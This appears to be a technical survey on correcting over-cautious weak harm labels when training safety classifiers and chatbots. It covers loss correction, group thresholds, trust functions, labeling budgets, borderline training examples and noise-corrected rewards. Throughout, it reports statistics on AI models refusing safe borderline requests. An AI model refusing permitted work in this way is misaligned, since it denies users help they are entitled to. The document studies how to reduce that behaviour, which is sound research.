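When false alarms are spread evenly across safe requests, the class-conditional assumption holds and the correction works. Raising the refusal threshold from 0.50 to 0.64 changes decisions only on doubtful requests. For example, if a request has a 40% chance of being harmful, false alarms in the training labels raise the student's score for it to between 0.50 and 0.64, so the student would refuse it at the old threshold but answer it at the new one.

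When the false alarms fall mostly on borderline requests, those requests stay above the corrected threshold. Forward correction also overestimates their risk. Its best fit for a borderline request is (0.77 − 0.30) / 0.68, or a 69% chance of harm, although the request is certainly safe.

The labels still contain enough information to fix this. Suppose the developer again sorts the requests by wording into an alarming group and an ordinary one. The false-alarm rate in the alarming group is 0.77, so its threshold is (1 + 0.77 − 0.02) / 2, or about 0.87. Borderline requests fall below that threshold and harmful ones fall above it. The ordinary group has a false-alarm rate of 0.02 and keeps a threshold of 0.50.

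A single threshold of 0.87 for all requests would work equally well here, but it would let through any mildly worded harmful requests that the labeler flags less often. Separate thresholds could still catch them, because they would be in the ordinary group, and that group's threshold would be 0.31 if the labeler missed 40% of them.

A rough estimate of the alarming group's false-alarm rate is enough. If all the group's requests are clear-cut, any estimate between about 0.56 and 0.97 puts the threshold in the right place. A sample of 20 verified-safe requests from the group would give an estimate in that range about 97% of the time.

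Learning the noisy probabilities is harder. The slope in the alarming group is only 0.21, because the labeler treats safe and harmful requests there almost alike. Under Natarajan and colleagues' error bound, the same guarantee requires about 67 times as many weak labels as clean ones, compared with 3.5 times when the false alarms are spread evenly. Nearly all the useful evidence comes from the group's 740 "safe" labels, 700 of which are correct.

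### A fixed rule

Now suppose the labeler's decision depends only on the text and involves no chance. Its rule flags 2,300 borderline requests, 100 other safe ones and 1,960 harmful ones. The totals are the same as before, but each request now has its own error rates, and the identity behind the corrections becomes

P(labeled unsafe | x) = ρ_s(x) + (1 − ρ_s(x) − ρ_u(x)) · P(truly unsafe | x)

If the rule flags x, the labeler would mark it "unsafe" whether or not it was harmful, so ρ_s(x) = 1 and ρ_u(x) = 0. If the rule doesn't flag x, then ρ_s(x) = 0 and ρ_u(x) = 1. The slope is zero either way:

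- flagged: P(labeled unsafe | x) = 1 + **0** · P(truly unsafe | x)
- not flagged: P(labeled unsafe | x) = 0 + **0** · P(truly unsafe | x)

The clean probability has dropped out of the equation. Once we know the text, the label provides no further information about harm.

Forward correction with the average rates can't recover it. The forward loss is lowest at q = 1 for a request that is always labeled "unsafe" and at q = 0 for one that is always labeled "safe". The corrected student therefore reproduces the rule exactly, as it would with any other fixed matrix that has a positive slope. Backward correction pushes q toward 1.03 and −0.44, which leads to the same decisions. Changing the threshold doesn't help either, because the student's scores are all 0 or 1.

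Although this looks like memorization, early stopping on held-out weak labels won't prevent it. A student that has learned the rule behind the weak labels predicts new ones perfectly, so its held-out accuracy doesn't fall as it would if the student had memorized individual labels.

Developers can use that difference to check whether false alarms are random or systematic. If a trusted set shows a 30% false-alarm rate and the student agrees with 76% of held-out weak labels, the false alarms could be close to random. If the student agrees with 99%, nearly all of them are systematic. The check doesn't work without the trusted set, because a labeler that makes no mistakes is also perfectly predictable.

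A fixed rule is easy to undo if it applies a cutoff to reasonably accurate scores. For example, a labeler might flag every request that it scores as having more than a 10% chance of harm. The scores contain more information than the labels, so the developer can run the labeler again, keep the scores, and apply a different cutoff. This doesn't help when the labeler also gives harmless borderline requests high scores.

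### Why a capable student learns the rule

A language model that always picks its most likely answer is a fixed rule, however complicated. Its errors within the borderline group appear random only when the student model can't reproduce them, so a stronger student can make the same labels fully predictable. Labels from many human annotators are partly random, because a different annotator might have decided differently.

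Rules that react to wording should be easy for a strong student model to learn, since a model that can process the meaning of a whole request can certainly detect a phrase. Lyu and Rahmani's labeler applied eight written rules, and scores from the classifiers that Lek and colleagues tested often jumped to near certainty because of a single alarming phrase.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for linear students trained with squared loss. In the simplest case, the student's error has two parts:

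student's error = error after training on clean labels + the part of the labeler's error that the student can represent

The student filters out the rest of the labeler's error. In one of the paper's examples, the weak labelers have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. If strong language models behave similarly, accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a harm labeler. In the running example, a labeler with a 30% false-alarm rate would cause no lasting errors on clear-cut requests if its false alarms were random, while one with a 20% rate would teach the student to refuse 1,600 safe requests if its false alarms followed a learnable rule.

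A developer can't tell from unlabeled requests which kind of labeler it has. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs and weak labels, where the student improves on a particular labeler in one and does worse than it in the other. Clean labels can distinguish the two situations, and the number needed depends on how many directions of error remain unknown, not on the size of the student. When a developer is choosing how to weight several labelers, there are fewer of these directions than labelers.

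The length of training may matter too. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a small nonlinear network that learns from a linear one. With plenty of data, the nonlinear network corrects some of the linear network's errors early on, but further training can make it worse. A developer would need verified requests to find the right stopping point, because agreement with the weak labels may keep rising past that point.

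### Evidence from text

The best-known experiment on text, *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022), compared random label flips with labels from word lists. One rule identified news about Africa by the names of African countries and their capitals. This is a fixed rule in the sense above, and it makes mistakes for the same reason as a harm labeler that reacts to alarming words.

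Making 70% of the labels wrong at random lowered accuracy on English news topics by only about 10%. On Hausa news, where word lists had mislabeled about 50% of the examples, performance fell by up to 35%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Hausa training set had about 2,000 examples and the English one had 108,000.

They also tested several remedies, including forward correction with the true noise matrix, which ruled out error in estimating the matrix as a reason for poor results. The best remedy beat plain training with early stopping by less than 4% on random flips and less than 1.5% on word-list labels. BERT's training loss helps explain the difference. With random flips, wrong labels had clearly higher losses than correct ones when training stopped, but with word lists the losses overlapped much more, so BERT was learning the wrong labels about as easily as the right ones.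 A follow-up, *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023), left out random flips because BERT already coped with them.

*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) made a cleaner comparison by adding different kinds of error to the same data. The task was to tag each word in English tweets with its part of speech, and up to 20% of the labels were wrong. Some errors were random, some depended only on the true class, and some came from human annotators who had disagreed with the final label. The model's true accuracy stayed high with the first two kinds but fell steadily as the share of human errors grew.

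When Chong and colleagues measured accuracy on test labels that had the same errors, it appeared to rise for the harder kinds of human error. Similarly, a student that learned an over-cautious rule would score very well on a test set from the same labeler, so only verified labels would reveal the over-refusal.

Recent work is consistent with this, though none of it concerns harm labels. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) degraded images and table entries, then had a group of classifiers label them. Two popular noise-handling methods, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on these labels in ways they didn't when unreliable labelers produced errors at similar rates. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found that wrong labels hurt GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2 models more than typing or grammatical errors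 did. The damage was mainly in task-specific layers, so the rest of the model might still be able to tell borderline requests from harmful ones.

Researchers have also begun to use language models to generate realistic label errors. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to label linked text documents, and between 25% and 58% of the labels were wrong. Researchers still need to run an experiment on harm labels that keeps the false-alarm rate fixed and changes only which requests are wrongly labeled unsafe.

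### When ignoring the noise is safe

If corrections help so little, a developer might reasonably skip them. In *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue for training a simple classifier on features from a pretrained network, treating the noisy labels as correct.

They prove that when every example clearly belongs to one class, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones if and only if the labeler's most common answer is correct for every kind of input. For harm labels, this condition means that ρ_s(x) and ρ_u(x) are both below 0.5 for every request. Borderline safe requests in the running example violate it, because the labeler flags them 77% of the time.

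They measure how much the noisy labels reveal about the right decision with a quantity called relative signal strength. With two classes it is

signal = (noisy probability − 0.5) / (clean probability − 0.5), or zero if this is negative

An ordinary safe request in the example has a signal of (0.02 − 0.5) / (0 − 0.5) = 0.96. For a borderline request, the same ratio, (0.77 − 0.5) / (0 − 0.5), is negative, so the signal is zero. Borderline requests make up 30% of the pool. *Ignorance Is Bliss* shows that, without further assumptions, no method that uses only noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below half that share, or 15%. Ignoring the noise gives an error of 30%, and guessing at random on borderline requests would give 15%. The limit doesn't apply to corrections that also use a developer's knowledge that the labeler is over-cautious.

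Borderline requests need a stricter condition, because ignoring the noise is always safe for them only if the two error rates (safe labeled "unsafe" and unsafe labeled "safe") are equal for each request. Over-cautious labels violate this condition by definition, since they mislabel safe requests at a higher rate than unsafe ones.

With this method, a linear classifier on pretrained features reached 95.7% accuracy on a version of CIFAR-10 in which people had mislabeled 40% of the images. On CIFAR-100 with human labeling errors, it reached 83.2%, compared with 73.8% for the best of four specialized methods, though the pretrained features probably account for much of that lead. The team estimated that a wrong label was the most common one for at most 4% of the CIFAR-10 images.

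Some harm labelers may meet the condition on average, since most of the safety classifiers tested on borderline requests flagged well under half of them. But a classifier that flags 20% of borderline requests could still flag nearly every one that contains a particular phrase. A linear classifier might be too simple to learn a complicated rule, but it could probably learn a tendency to flag alarming words.

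### A noise matrix for each group

Training can also treat the groups separately, as the separate thresholds do. Each group gets its own matrix, built from its two error rates, and forward correction uses the matrix for the request's group. This makes the weaker assumption that errors are random within each group and class.

A single matrix can't fit groups that differ this much. The average rate of 0.30 is 47 percentage points too low for borderline requests and 28 points too high for other safe ones. That is a total error of 75 points, and no other single rate would have a smaller total. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) proves a lower bound of this kind for any two groups.

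With a trusted set, a developer can count the errors in each group. Estimating a group's false-alarm rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 70 to 80 verified-safe requests, so ten groups would take up to 800. Estimating miss rates takes even more checks, so the developer may have to assume that all groups have the same miss rate, which would be risky if the labeler often misses mildly worded harm.

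Recovering the error rates without a trusted set requires stronger conditions. For known groups and two classes, Liu and colleagues assume one informative weak label per request and at least two informative features that are independent of each other within each true class. The features then act as extra labels. If the groups are unknown, even two groups require seven such features. These would be hard to find for harm labels, because alarming words, sensitive topics and an aggressive tone often occur together.

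The choice of features also affects the accuracy of the estimates in practice. On CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, Liu and colleagues' estimates were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points per matrix entry with features learned from the noisy labels, and 2.5 points with features learned without labels. For harm labels, this suggests estimating the rates with a pretrained model's representations before fine-tuning on the weak labels.

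Smaller groups describe the errors better, but they also show where the weak labels are useless. If a developer splits the borderline requests into those the rule always flags and those it never flags, the flagged group has a false-alarm rate of one and a slope of zero, so no threshold works for that group. A developer who finds such a group in the trusted set should discard the group's weak labels and verify some of its requests by hand.

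### Matrices that vary with the request

A more flexible approach lets the two error rates change smoothly with the text. But Xia and colleagues pointed out that such error rates can fit almost any probabilities of the true labels. In a construction by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, the false-alarm rate and the catch rate (one minus the miss rate) both equal the request's flag rate. These rates describe a labeler whose answers don't depend on the truth.

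Extra assumptions are therefore unavoidable. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists three from earlier work:

- The error rates stay below a known limit.
- Each example's matrix is a mixture of a few matrices for its parts.
- Some additional information about the matrix is available.

The limit usually has to exclude cases where most labels are wrong, but those are the cases where borderline requests need correction. The mixture assumption seems more natural for text, since a request about killing a computer process combines an alarming verb with a harmless object. But the developer still has to learn the matrices for the parts. *Approximating Instance-Dependent Noise via Instance-Confidence Embedding* (2021) simplifies the problem differently by replacing each example's matrix with one trainable number that represents confidence in the example's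 label.

Repeated labels can also provide information, but Liu and colleagues' proof that three labels per example are enough requires the labels to be independent and informative. They call a label informative if the two error rates for that example don't add up to one. Labels assigned by a fixed rule don't meet this condition.

The theorem they build on also requires the example to have some chance of being safe and some chance of being harmful. If a request is certainly safe, even a thousand independent labels can only measure how often the labeler flags it. A 77% flag rate could come from a safe request with a 77% false-alarm rate or a harmful one with a 23% miss rate.

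A trusted set resolves this ambiguity because it provides the true class. A developer could train a small model on verified-safe requests to predict which ones the labeler flags, and use its output as ρ_s(x). This needs fewer examples than estimating a separate rate for each group if the rate changes gradually with the wording. But where the predicted rate is close to one, the slope is again close to zero, and the labels carry almost no information about the true class for the correction to recover.

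### Scoring individual labels

The remaining approach estimates how likely each label is to be correct. Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, build this into forward correction. For a request labeled "unsafe", Bayes' rule gives

P(labeled unsafe | truly unsafe, x) = confidence × P(labeled unsafe | x) / P(truly unsafe | x)

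Here, confidence is the probability that the "unsafe" label is right. The numerator comes from a network trained on the weak labels and the denominator from the student's current prediction, so the estimate changes during training. With more than two classes, the method also needs anchor points to show which wrong label is most likely, but two classes leave only one possible wrong label.

The score fills in only one row of the request's matrix. For a request labeled "unsafe", the method takes the false-alarm rate from an average over requests labeled "safe". In the running example, this average would be about 0.12 even with perfect scores, far below the 0.77 rate for borderline requests. A low score can still weaken the push toward "unsafe", but the correction is incomplete.

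On the Clothing1M photos, the method reached 73.4% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for ordinary forward correction and 70.1% for Co-Teaching. But the confidence scores it used came from a classifier trained on the dataset's roughly 50,000 clean labels. Berthon and colleagues also suggest using the labeler's own confidence, which adds no cost. The method tolerated random errors in the scores in a small synthetic test, but an over-cautious labeler's scores are likely to be wrong in a consistent direction, since the labeler may be very confident about its false alarms.

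In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network on verified examples to predict whether each weak label is correct. The network uses the labeler's internal activations instead of its stated confidence. The strong student then trains only on the labels with the highest scores. The table shows the student's average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with the same number of training examples for each method. The labeler had 1 billion parameters for the OLMo2 students and 0.6 billion for the Qwen3 students.

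| Student accuracy (%) | Random weak labels | Chosen by labeler's confidence | Chosen by trust function | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 7B | 69.3 | 69.2 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2, 13B | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 78.5 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

Training on the labels that the trust function kept matched training on correct labels for five of eight students and beat it for one. The labeler's own confidence barely helped for the students in the table. About 98% of the labels that the trust function kept were correct. The trust function had learned from a different set of multiple-choice questions, so the verified examples didn't have to match the new ones exactly. However, it became less reliable when the task format changed.

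This is the most promising result for a labeler that follows a fixed rule. A trust function learns from individual labels known to be right or wrong, so it can identify false alarms that no matrix can correct, provided the labeler's activations distinguish them from real harm. In the running example, a perfect trust function would remove the 2,300 false alarms on borderline requests and keep the 700 correct "safe" labels.

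A weaker filter could easily discard correct labels along with the wrong ones. Berthon and colleagues show a similar failure in a method that keeps the examples with the lowest training loss. The method selects mostly from regions where labels are reliable. A filter that did this to harm labels would remove most borderline requests, so a developer should compare their share of the data before and after filtering.

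## Correction compared with training on the trusted examples

Loss correction uses verified examples mainly to estimate two error rates. The same examples could instead train the student directly, without a noise matrix or any assumption about how the errors are distributed. In an experiment on clothing photos, direct training helped far more than correction. Studies of medical images and general language tasks found that a fairly small number of verified examples can do as well as a much larger set of weak labels, but they did not test correction with a noise matrix. Recent work on chatbots has measured how much borderline examples reduce over-refusal, but none of it seems to include loss correction for comparison.

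### Clothing photos

Patrini and colleagues tried using clean labels both to correct for noise and as training examples on Clothing1M, which has 50,000 clean training labels alongside its million noisy ones. They estimated the noise matrix by comparing the clean and noisy labels of the same photos, so the correction relied on a far larger trusted set than most developers could collect.

| Training data and loss | Accuracy (%) |
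|---|---|
| 1 million noisy labels, no correction | 68.9 |
| 1 million noisy labels, backward correction | 69.1 |
| 1 million noisy labels, forward correction | 69.8 |
| 50,000 clean labels only | 75.2 |
| Forward correction on noisy labels, then fine-tuning on clean ones | 80.4 |

Training only on the clean labels, without the million noisy photos, gained more than 6 points, compared with 0.9 points from using those labels to build a noise matrix.

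The noisy photos were still useful, since the last network beat the one trained on clean labels alone by 5.2 points. But we can't tell how much of that gain came from the correction, because Patrini and colleagues only had time to fine-tune the forward-corrected network. The uncorrected network was 0.9 points behind it before fine-tuning, and might have done almost as well if it had been fine-tuned too.

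### Ten clean examples per class

Zhu, Shen and colleagues ran a broader test on eight English datasets in *Weaker Than You Think* (2023). Four datasets involve classifying texts such as news stories and reviews, two involve identifying relations between terms, and two involve finding names. Simple rules, such as keyword patterns, supplied many of the weak labels. The team compared plain training on these labels with four more elaborate methods, none of which uses a noise matrix. One learns a weight for each label, another learns to correct labels, and the other two, BOND and COSINE, retrain the model on its own predictions.

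All the methods needed clean examples to choose their settings and decide when to stop training. When Zhu and colleagues used weak labels for this instead, the trained models were barely more accurate than the weak labels and no better than models with randomly chosen settings.

Since the clean examples were necessary anyway, the team tried training on them. With fewer than five per class, COSINE beat a model fine-tuned on the clean examples alone. On most of the classification tasks, fine-tuning matched COSINE at 10 to 20 per class. For finding names, fine-tuning needed 50 clean sentences to match COSINE in one dataset and 400 in the other, though 400 was only 0.3% of the number of weakly labeled sentences that COSINE used.

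A model trained in the ordinary way on the weak labels and then on the clean ones did about as well as the elaborate methods, even with only five clean examples per class. With 50 per class, including the weak labels improved performance by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets, compared with training on the clean examples alone.

Loss correction might have done better than the methods in this test, but the WALNUT results give only mixed support for that. Gold loss correction beat training on the verified examples alone on word tasks but not on document tasks.

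The choice of clean examples also matters. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of clean examples whose label matched the weak label. Performance was best when around 50% matched and dropped substantially above 70%. Examples that contradict the weak labels seem to be the ones that undo the bias.

In the running example, 76% of a random sample would match, which is too many by this standard. Only 53% would match in the alarming group (the 3,000 borderline and 2,000 harmful requests), so it makes sense to take most of the fine-tuning examples from that group. Estimating the overall error rates would still require the sampling weights.

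### What a labeling budget buys

Mallen and Belrose assumed that a verified label costs $1 and a weak one $0.10, then looked for the best way to spend a fixed budget on the two. A small Qwen model supplied the weak labels. They trained the student, Llama-3 8B, on weak labels first and then on verified ones.

On average over five language tasks, the best way to spend the labeling budget depended on its size. Buying only weak labels was best up to about $64, a mixture of weak and verified labels was best from $256 to just under $1,024, and buying only verified labels was best from $1,024 up. The next table gives more detail for three of the tasks.

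| Budget | Best accuracy (%) | Weak share of all labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60 | 100% |
| $65 | 70 | 100% |
| $257 | 77 | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82 | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87 | 0% |

With a budget of $257, the best mix is roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 verified ones, with about half the money spent on each type. With $1,025, the best mix still includes some weak labels, but only about 4% of the budget goes to them.

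Larger students need fewer verified labels. On exam questions from many subjects, 1,024 verified labels did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but they brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with just 10 examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, though its earlier training may have made exam questions unusually easy for it. Current strong students are more capable than these models, so they may need even fewer.

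After the weak stage, Mallen and Belrose chose to verify the examples on which the student's prediction was closest to 50%. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a $257 budget and made no difference at the other budgets in the table. The method also requires a pause between the two stages while people check the chosen examples.

These thresholds may not hold for over-cautious labels, because nothing in this study's set-up pushed the weak labeler's errors toward one class. The pool and the test sets had equal numbers of both classes.

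A one-sided bias could move the budget thresholds either way. If the false alarms are random within the safe class, adjusting the student's decision threshold removes most of their effect, and weak labels could stay worthwhile at larger budgets. If the false alarms follow a pattern that the student can learn, adding more weak labels only reinforces it, so verified labels should become worthwhile at smaller budgets.

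The pattern of errors also affects which examples the student is uncertain about. When the false alarms on borderline requests are random, an ideal student scores those requests at about 0.77, closer to 0.5 than any others, so selecting uncertain examples would find exactly those requests. If the false alarms follow a fixed rule that the student has learned, the student is as confident about them as about everything else, and selecting uncertain examples would miss them.

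### When weak labels start to hurt

With enough verified examples, adding weak labels can make a student model less accurate. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, had a general medical model label images, then trained smaller networks on mixtures of its labels and experts' labels. The weak labels helped when there were few expert labels, but began to lower accuracy at about 100 expert labels for tissue slides, 20 to 50 for skin photos, and 250 to 500 for chest X-rays.

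Their explanation depends on whether the labeler's errors are independent. Independent errors average out, so adding more weak labels never hurts. Systematic errors don't average out, and they leave the student with an extra error δ however many weak labels it sees. Suppose that a student trained on n verified examples has an avoidable error of α/n^β, which shrinks as n grows. Weak labels stop helping when this error falls to δ, which happens at

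**n = (α / δ)^(1/β)**

For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, a systematic error of 0.10 puts the crossover at 100 verified examples. Halving the error to 0.05 moves it to 400. A correction that removed part of the systematic error could therefore keep the weak labels useful up to a larger number of verified examples.

The noise-robust losses in the study did not move the crossover. With 1,000 expert labels for skin photos, methods such as Co-Teaching did recover 0.11 to 0.13 of AUC, the measure of how well a model ranks examples. Co-Teaching doesn't use a noise matrix, so a forward correction with accurate rates might behave differently. Xu and colleagues trained on both kinds of label at once and weighted each source by its size, so a large set of weak labels could outweigh the expert labels. Training on the expert labels last should reduce that problem.

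A simple rule for deciding whether to include the weak labels is to train a student on the verified examples alone, compare its AUC with the labeler's on the same verified validation set, and add the weak labels only if the student's AUC is lower. The rule was right in 39 of 42 tests, and it can work with as few as 10 to 50 validation labels.

For a labeler that gives only "safe" or "unsafe", AUC is the average of its accuracy on the two classes. The running example's labeler gets 70% of safe requests and 98% of unsafe ones right, so its AUC is 0.84. With 25 verified requests of each class, that figure would have a margin of error of about 0.09, so a validation set this small can reliably detect only large differences in AUC.

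### Training on borderline examples

The most relevant experiments on harm data add harmless borderline requests, with proper answers, to a chatbot's training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 examples from their FalseReject dataset.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took harmful prompts paired with refusals and had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each prompt, so a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. They then compared training with 248 of these matched prompts as the benign data to training with about 22,000 ordinary instructions instead.

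In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained models to resist jailbreaks, using either the prompts that most often broke the model or a random selection. They repeated each run with an equal number of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks.

Each cell in the last two columns gives the rate without the borderline examples, then with them.

| Study and student | Borderline examples | Borderline requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
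|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3 8B | 1,300 | 55.4% → 35.3% | 5.3% → 4.4% |
| Xue and colleagues, Llama-3 8B | 248 | 99.9% → 59.2% | 1.4% → 8.0% |
| Xue and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 248 | 99.6% → 51.6% | 0.5% → 4.9% |
| Gupta and colleagues, Llama-3 8B, hardest prompts | 1,194 | 83.8% → 49.0% | 2.1% → 5.1% |
| Gupta and colleagues, Llama-3 8B, random prompts | 1,194 | 78.6% → 30.0% | 3.1% → 7.9% |

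The studies used different tests and definitions of refusal, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, over-refusal fell by 20 to 49 percentage points in every case, with no more than 1,300 borderline examples.

The trusted examples' similarity to the harmful training prompts seems to matter more than their quantity. In Xue and colleagues' study, the Llama student trained with 22,000 ordinary instructions refused 96% of school math problems, while the one trained with 248 matched prompts refused 1%. Zhang and colleagues saw a related effect. The share of prompts that Llama-3 8B handled acceptably rose from 57% to 99% on FalseReject's own test set, a much larger gain than on the OR-Bench prompts in the table.

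In four of the five rows, the students also answered 3 to 7 percentage points more of the harmful requests. Whether that is acceptable depends on the traffic and on how bad a miss is. If the changes carried over to the 3,000 borderline and 2,000 harmful requests in the running example, the student given the hardest-prompt training would answer 1,044 more borderline requests and 60 more harmful ones. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, those 60 misses would cancel out the benefit of 540 of the extra borderline answers. For the Llama student of Xue and colleagues, the 132 extra misses would cancel out the benefit of nearly all of the 1,219 extra borderline answers.

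FalseReject is the exception, as training on it did not increase harmful answers, possibly because its responses distinguish the safe reading of a request from the unsafe one instead of just complying. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) also kept its model safe, and reports that training on 3,000 borderline examples reduced over-refusal by 30% with ordinary fine-tuning and by 46% with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

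A model can be trained on a trusted set even if the set has no written answers. In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) find the direction in a model's internal activations that separates harmful requests from benign ones. They then train the model to shift its activations along that direction, away from refusal for borderline requests and toward refusal for harmful ones. The size of each shift depends on how strongly the request's activations already point toward refusal. The method only requires each request to be labelled harmless, borderline or harmful, which is close to what a trusted set of harm labels provides.

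### How much of this is about labels

In the experiments by Xue and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues, the prompts paired with refusals were meant to be harmful, and the chatbots over-refused because refusing spread to similar harmless prompts, not because a weak labeler had marked safe requests "unsafe". Borderline examples can therefore fix spillover and gaps in the data, neither of which a noise matrix can represent. However, these results don't show how well borderline examples would work if the training data contained thousands of safe requests mislabeled "unsafe".

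Some of the examples were also not strictly verified. No human checked FalseReject's training set, and Xue and colleagues accepted a prompt as harmless if GPT-4o answered it.

Over-refusal can fall without any borderline examples. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained Llama-3.1 8B on 256 safety examples and varied only how the responses were written. The model complied with 39% of the safe prompts in XSTest when the training responses gave a stock refusal followed by an explanation, and with 71% when they gave only the explanation. Compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

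Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, found something similar when they added reasoning to the refusals in 200 safety examples. Llama-2 70B's compliance rose from 64% to 96% on XSTest's safe prompts and barely changed on harmful ones. A fair comparison of verified labels with loss correction would have to use the same form of response for both.

The closest comparison so far is Nanda and colleagues' toxicity experiment, where the corrected and uncorrected models ended up almost equal after further training on human labels. But they had tens of thousands of those labels, so the result is weak evidence about smaller trusted sets.

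### What correction still adds

The best argument for correction is that it keeps the weak labels, which cover a wider range of requests than a small trusted set. A harm policy covers many subjects. FalseReject alone has 44 categories, so 300 verified requests would provide only about seven for each, while thousands of weak labels would cover them much more fully. The results on Clothing1M, and those of Mallen and Belrose at mid-sized budgets, support keeping weak data. However, training on the weak labels without correction and then fine-tuning on the trusted examples also keeps that data, so correction is only worth using if it gives better results than that.

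Correction also needs few examples. About 80 verified-safe requests usually put the refusal threshold within 0.05 of the right value. The advantage is limited, because 10 examples per class were enough for fine-tuning to catch up on some of the tasks in *Weaker Than You Think*. Harm labels probably need more than that, since pretraining teaches a model much of what makes a film review positive but not a particular developer's policy on lock-picking. They probably need fewer than the tasks of Mallen and Belrose, which took around 1,000 verified labels with an 8-billion-parameter student.

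The two approaches also combine well, especially when the correction is forward correction, because it and fine-tuning on verified labels both train the student to predict clean probabilities. If the developer instead fine-tunes an uncorrected student with a raised threshold, its scores shift from predicting the weak label toward clean probabilities. A threshold of 0.64 then becomes too lenient, and the developer has to choose it again on held-out verified requests.

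Fine-tuning on the trusted examples has a clear advantage when the false alarms follow a rule, because verified borderline requests directly contradict that rule. Correction with average error rates does not remove it. The trust function of Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead uses verified examples to filter the weak labels. They found that a student model trained on the filtered labels could serve as the next labeler, and that repeating the process increased the gains.

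### Choosing by budget and error pattern

The table gives a reasonable starting point for each case. The row limits are rough because they come mostly from general language tasks. They should be lower for very capable students.

| Verified examples | False alarms close to random | False alarms follow wording or a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 100 | Train on all the weak labels and adjust the threshold | Use a separate threshold for alarming requests if similar ones get different labels; otherwise discard their weak labels |
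| A few hundred | Train with forward correction, then fine-tune on the verified examples | Filter or discard weak labels on alarming requests, then fine-tune on verified examples, mostly from that group |
| About 1,000 or more | Fine-tune on the verified examples, with the weak stage first only if it improves held-out results | Train on the verified examples alone, unless filtered weak labels improve held-out results |

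The price of weak labels may not matter much. Mallen and Belrose found much the same pattern at three different prices, and a developer who already has weak labels pays nothing more to use them.

In the middle row, the verified examples for fine-tuning should include harmful requests as well as safe ones, because harmful answers often increased in the chatbot experiments. A developer with the resources for two training runs could also fine-tune a corrected and an uncorrected student on the same verified examples and test both on held-out requests, a comparison missing from the Clothing1M results.

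## Correcting an over-cautious judge used as a reward

The corrections so far apply to a fixed set of labels. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers, a judge scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An over-cautious judge withholds reward from some acceptable answers. The judge's two error rates can be used to correct the reward, much as they were used to correct the losses, but the correction has less effect here because common training algorithms already cancel most of the effect of random errors. The larger danger is that refusals score better than acceptable answers, and the standard correction can widen that gap.

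Most of the evidence comes from math and coding tasks, where a program or model judges whether an answer is correct. In that research, a "positive" is a rewarded answer, so an acceptable answer that the judge rejects is a false negative, and a harmful answer that it passes is a false positive. For harm labels, the false-negative rate is therefore the false-alarm rate ρ_s, and the false-positive rate is the miss rate ρ_u.

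### The corrected reward

Suppose the true reward is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for a harmful one. The judge has the error rates of the running example, so it rejects 30% of acceptable answers and passes 2% of harmful ones. Acceptable answers then earn 0.70 on average and harmful ones 0.02:

average observed reward = 0.02 + 0.68 × true reward

Solving for the true reward gives the backward-corrected reward:

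**corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)**

An answer that passes now gets a reward of (1 − 0.02) / 0.68 = 1.44, and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.02) / 0.68 = −0.03. Acceptable answers pass 70% of the time, so their average reward is 0.70 × 1.44 − 0.30 × 0.03 = 1. Harmful answers pass 2% of the time, so theirs is 0.02 × 1.44 − 0.98 × 0.03 = 0. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) adapted this formula from the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues.

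### What the correction changes

The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each answer.

The corrected reward is the observed reward shifted and stretched. Standard GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which undoes both changes. El Mansouri and colleagues point out that using the corrected reward in standard GRPO therefore has no effect.

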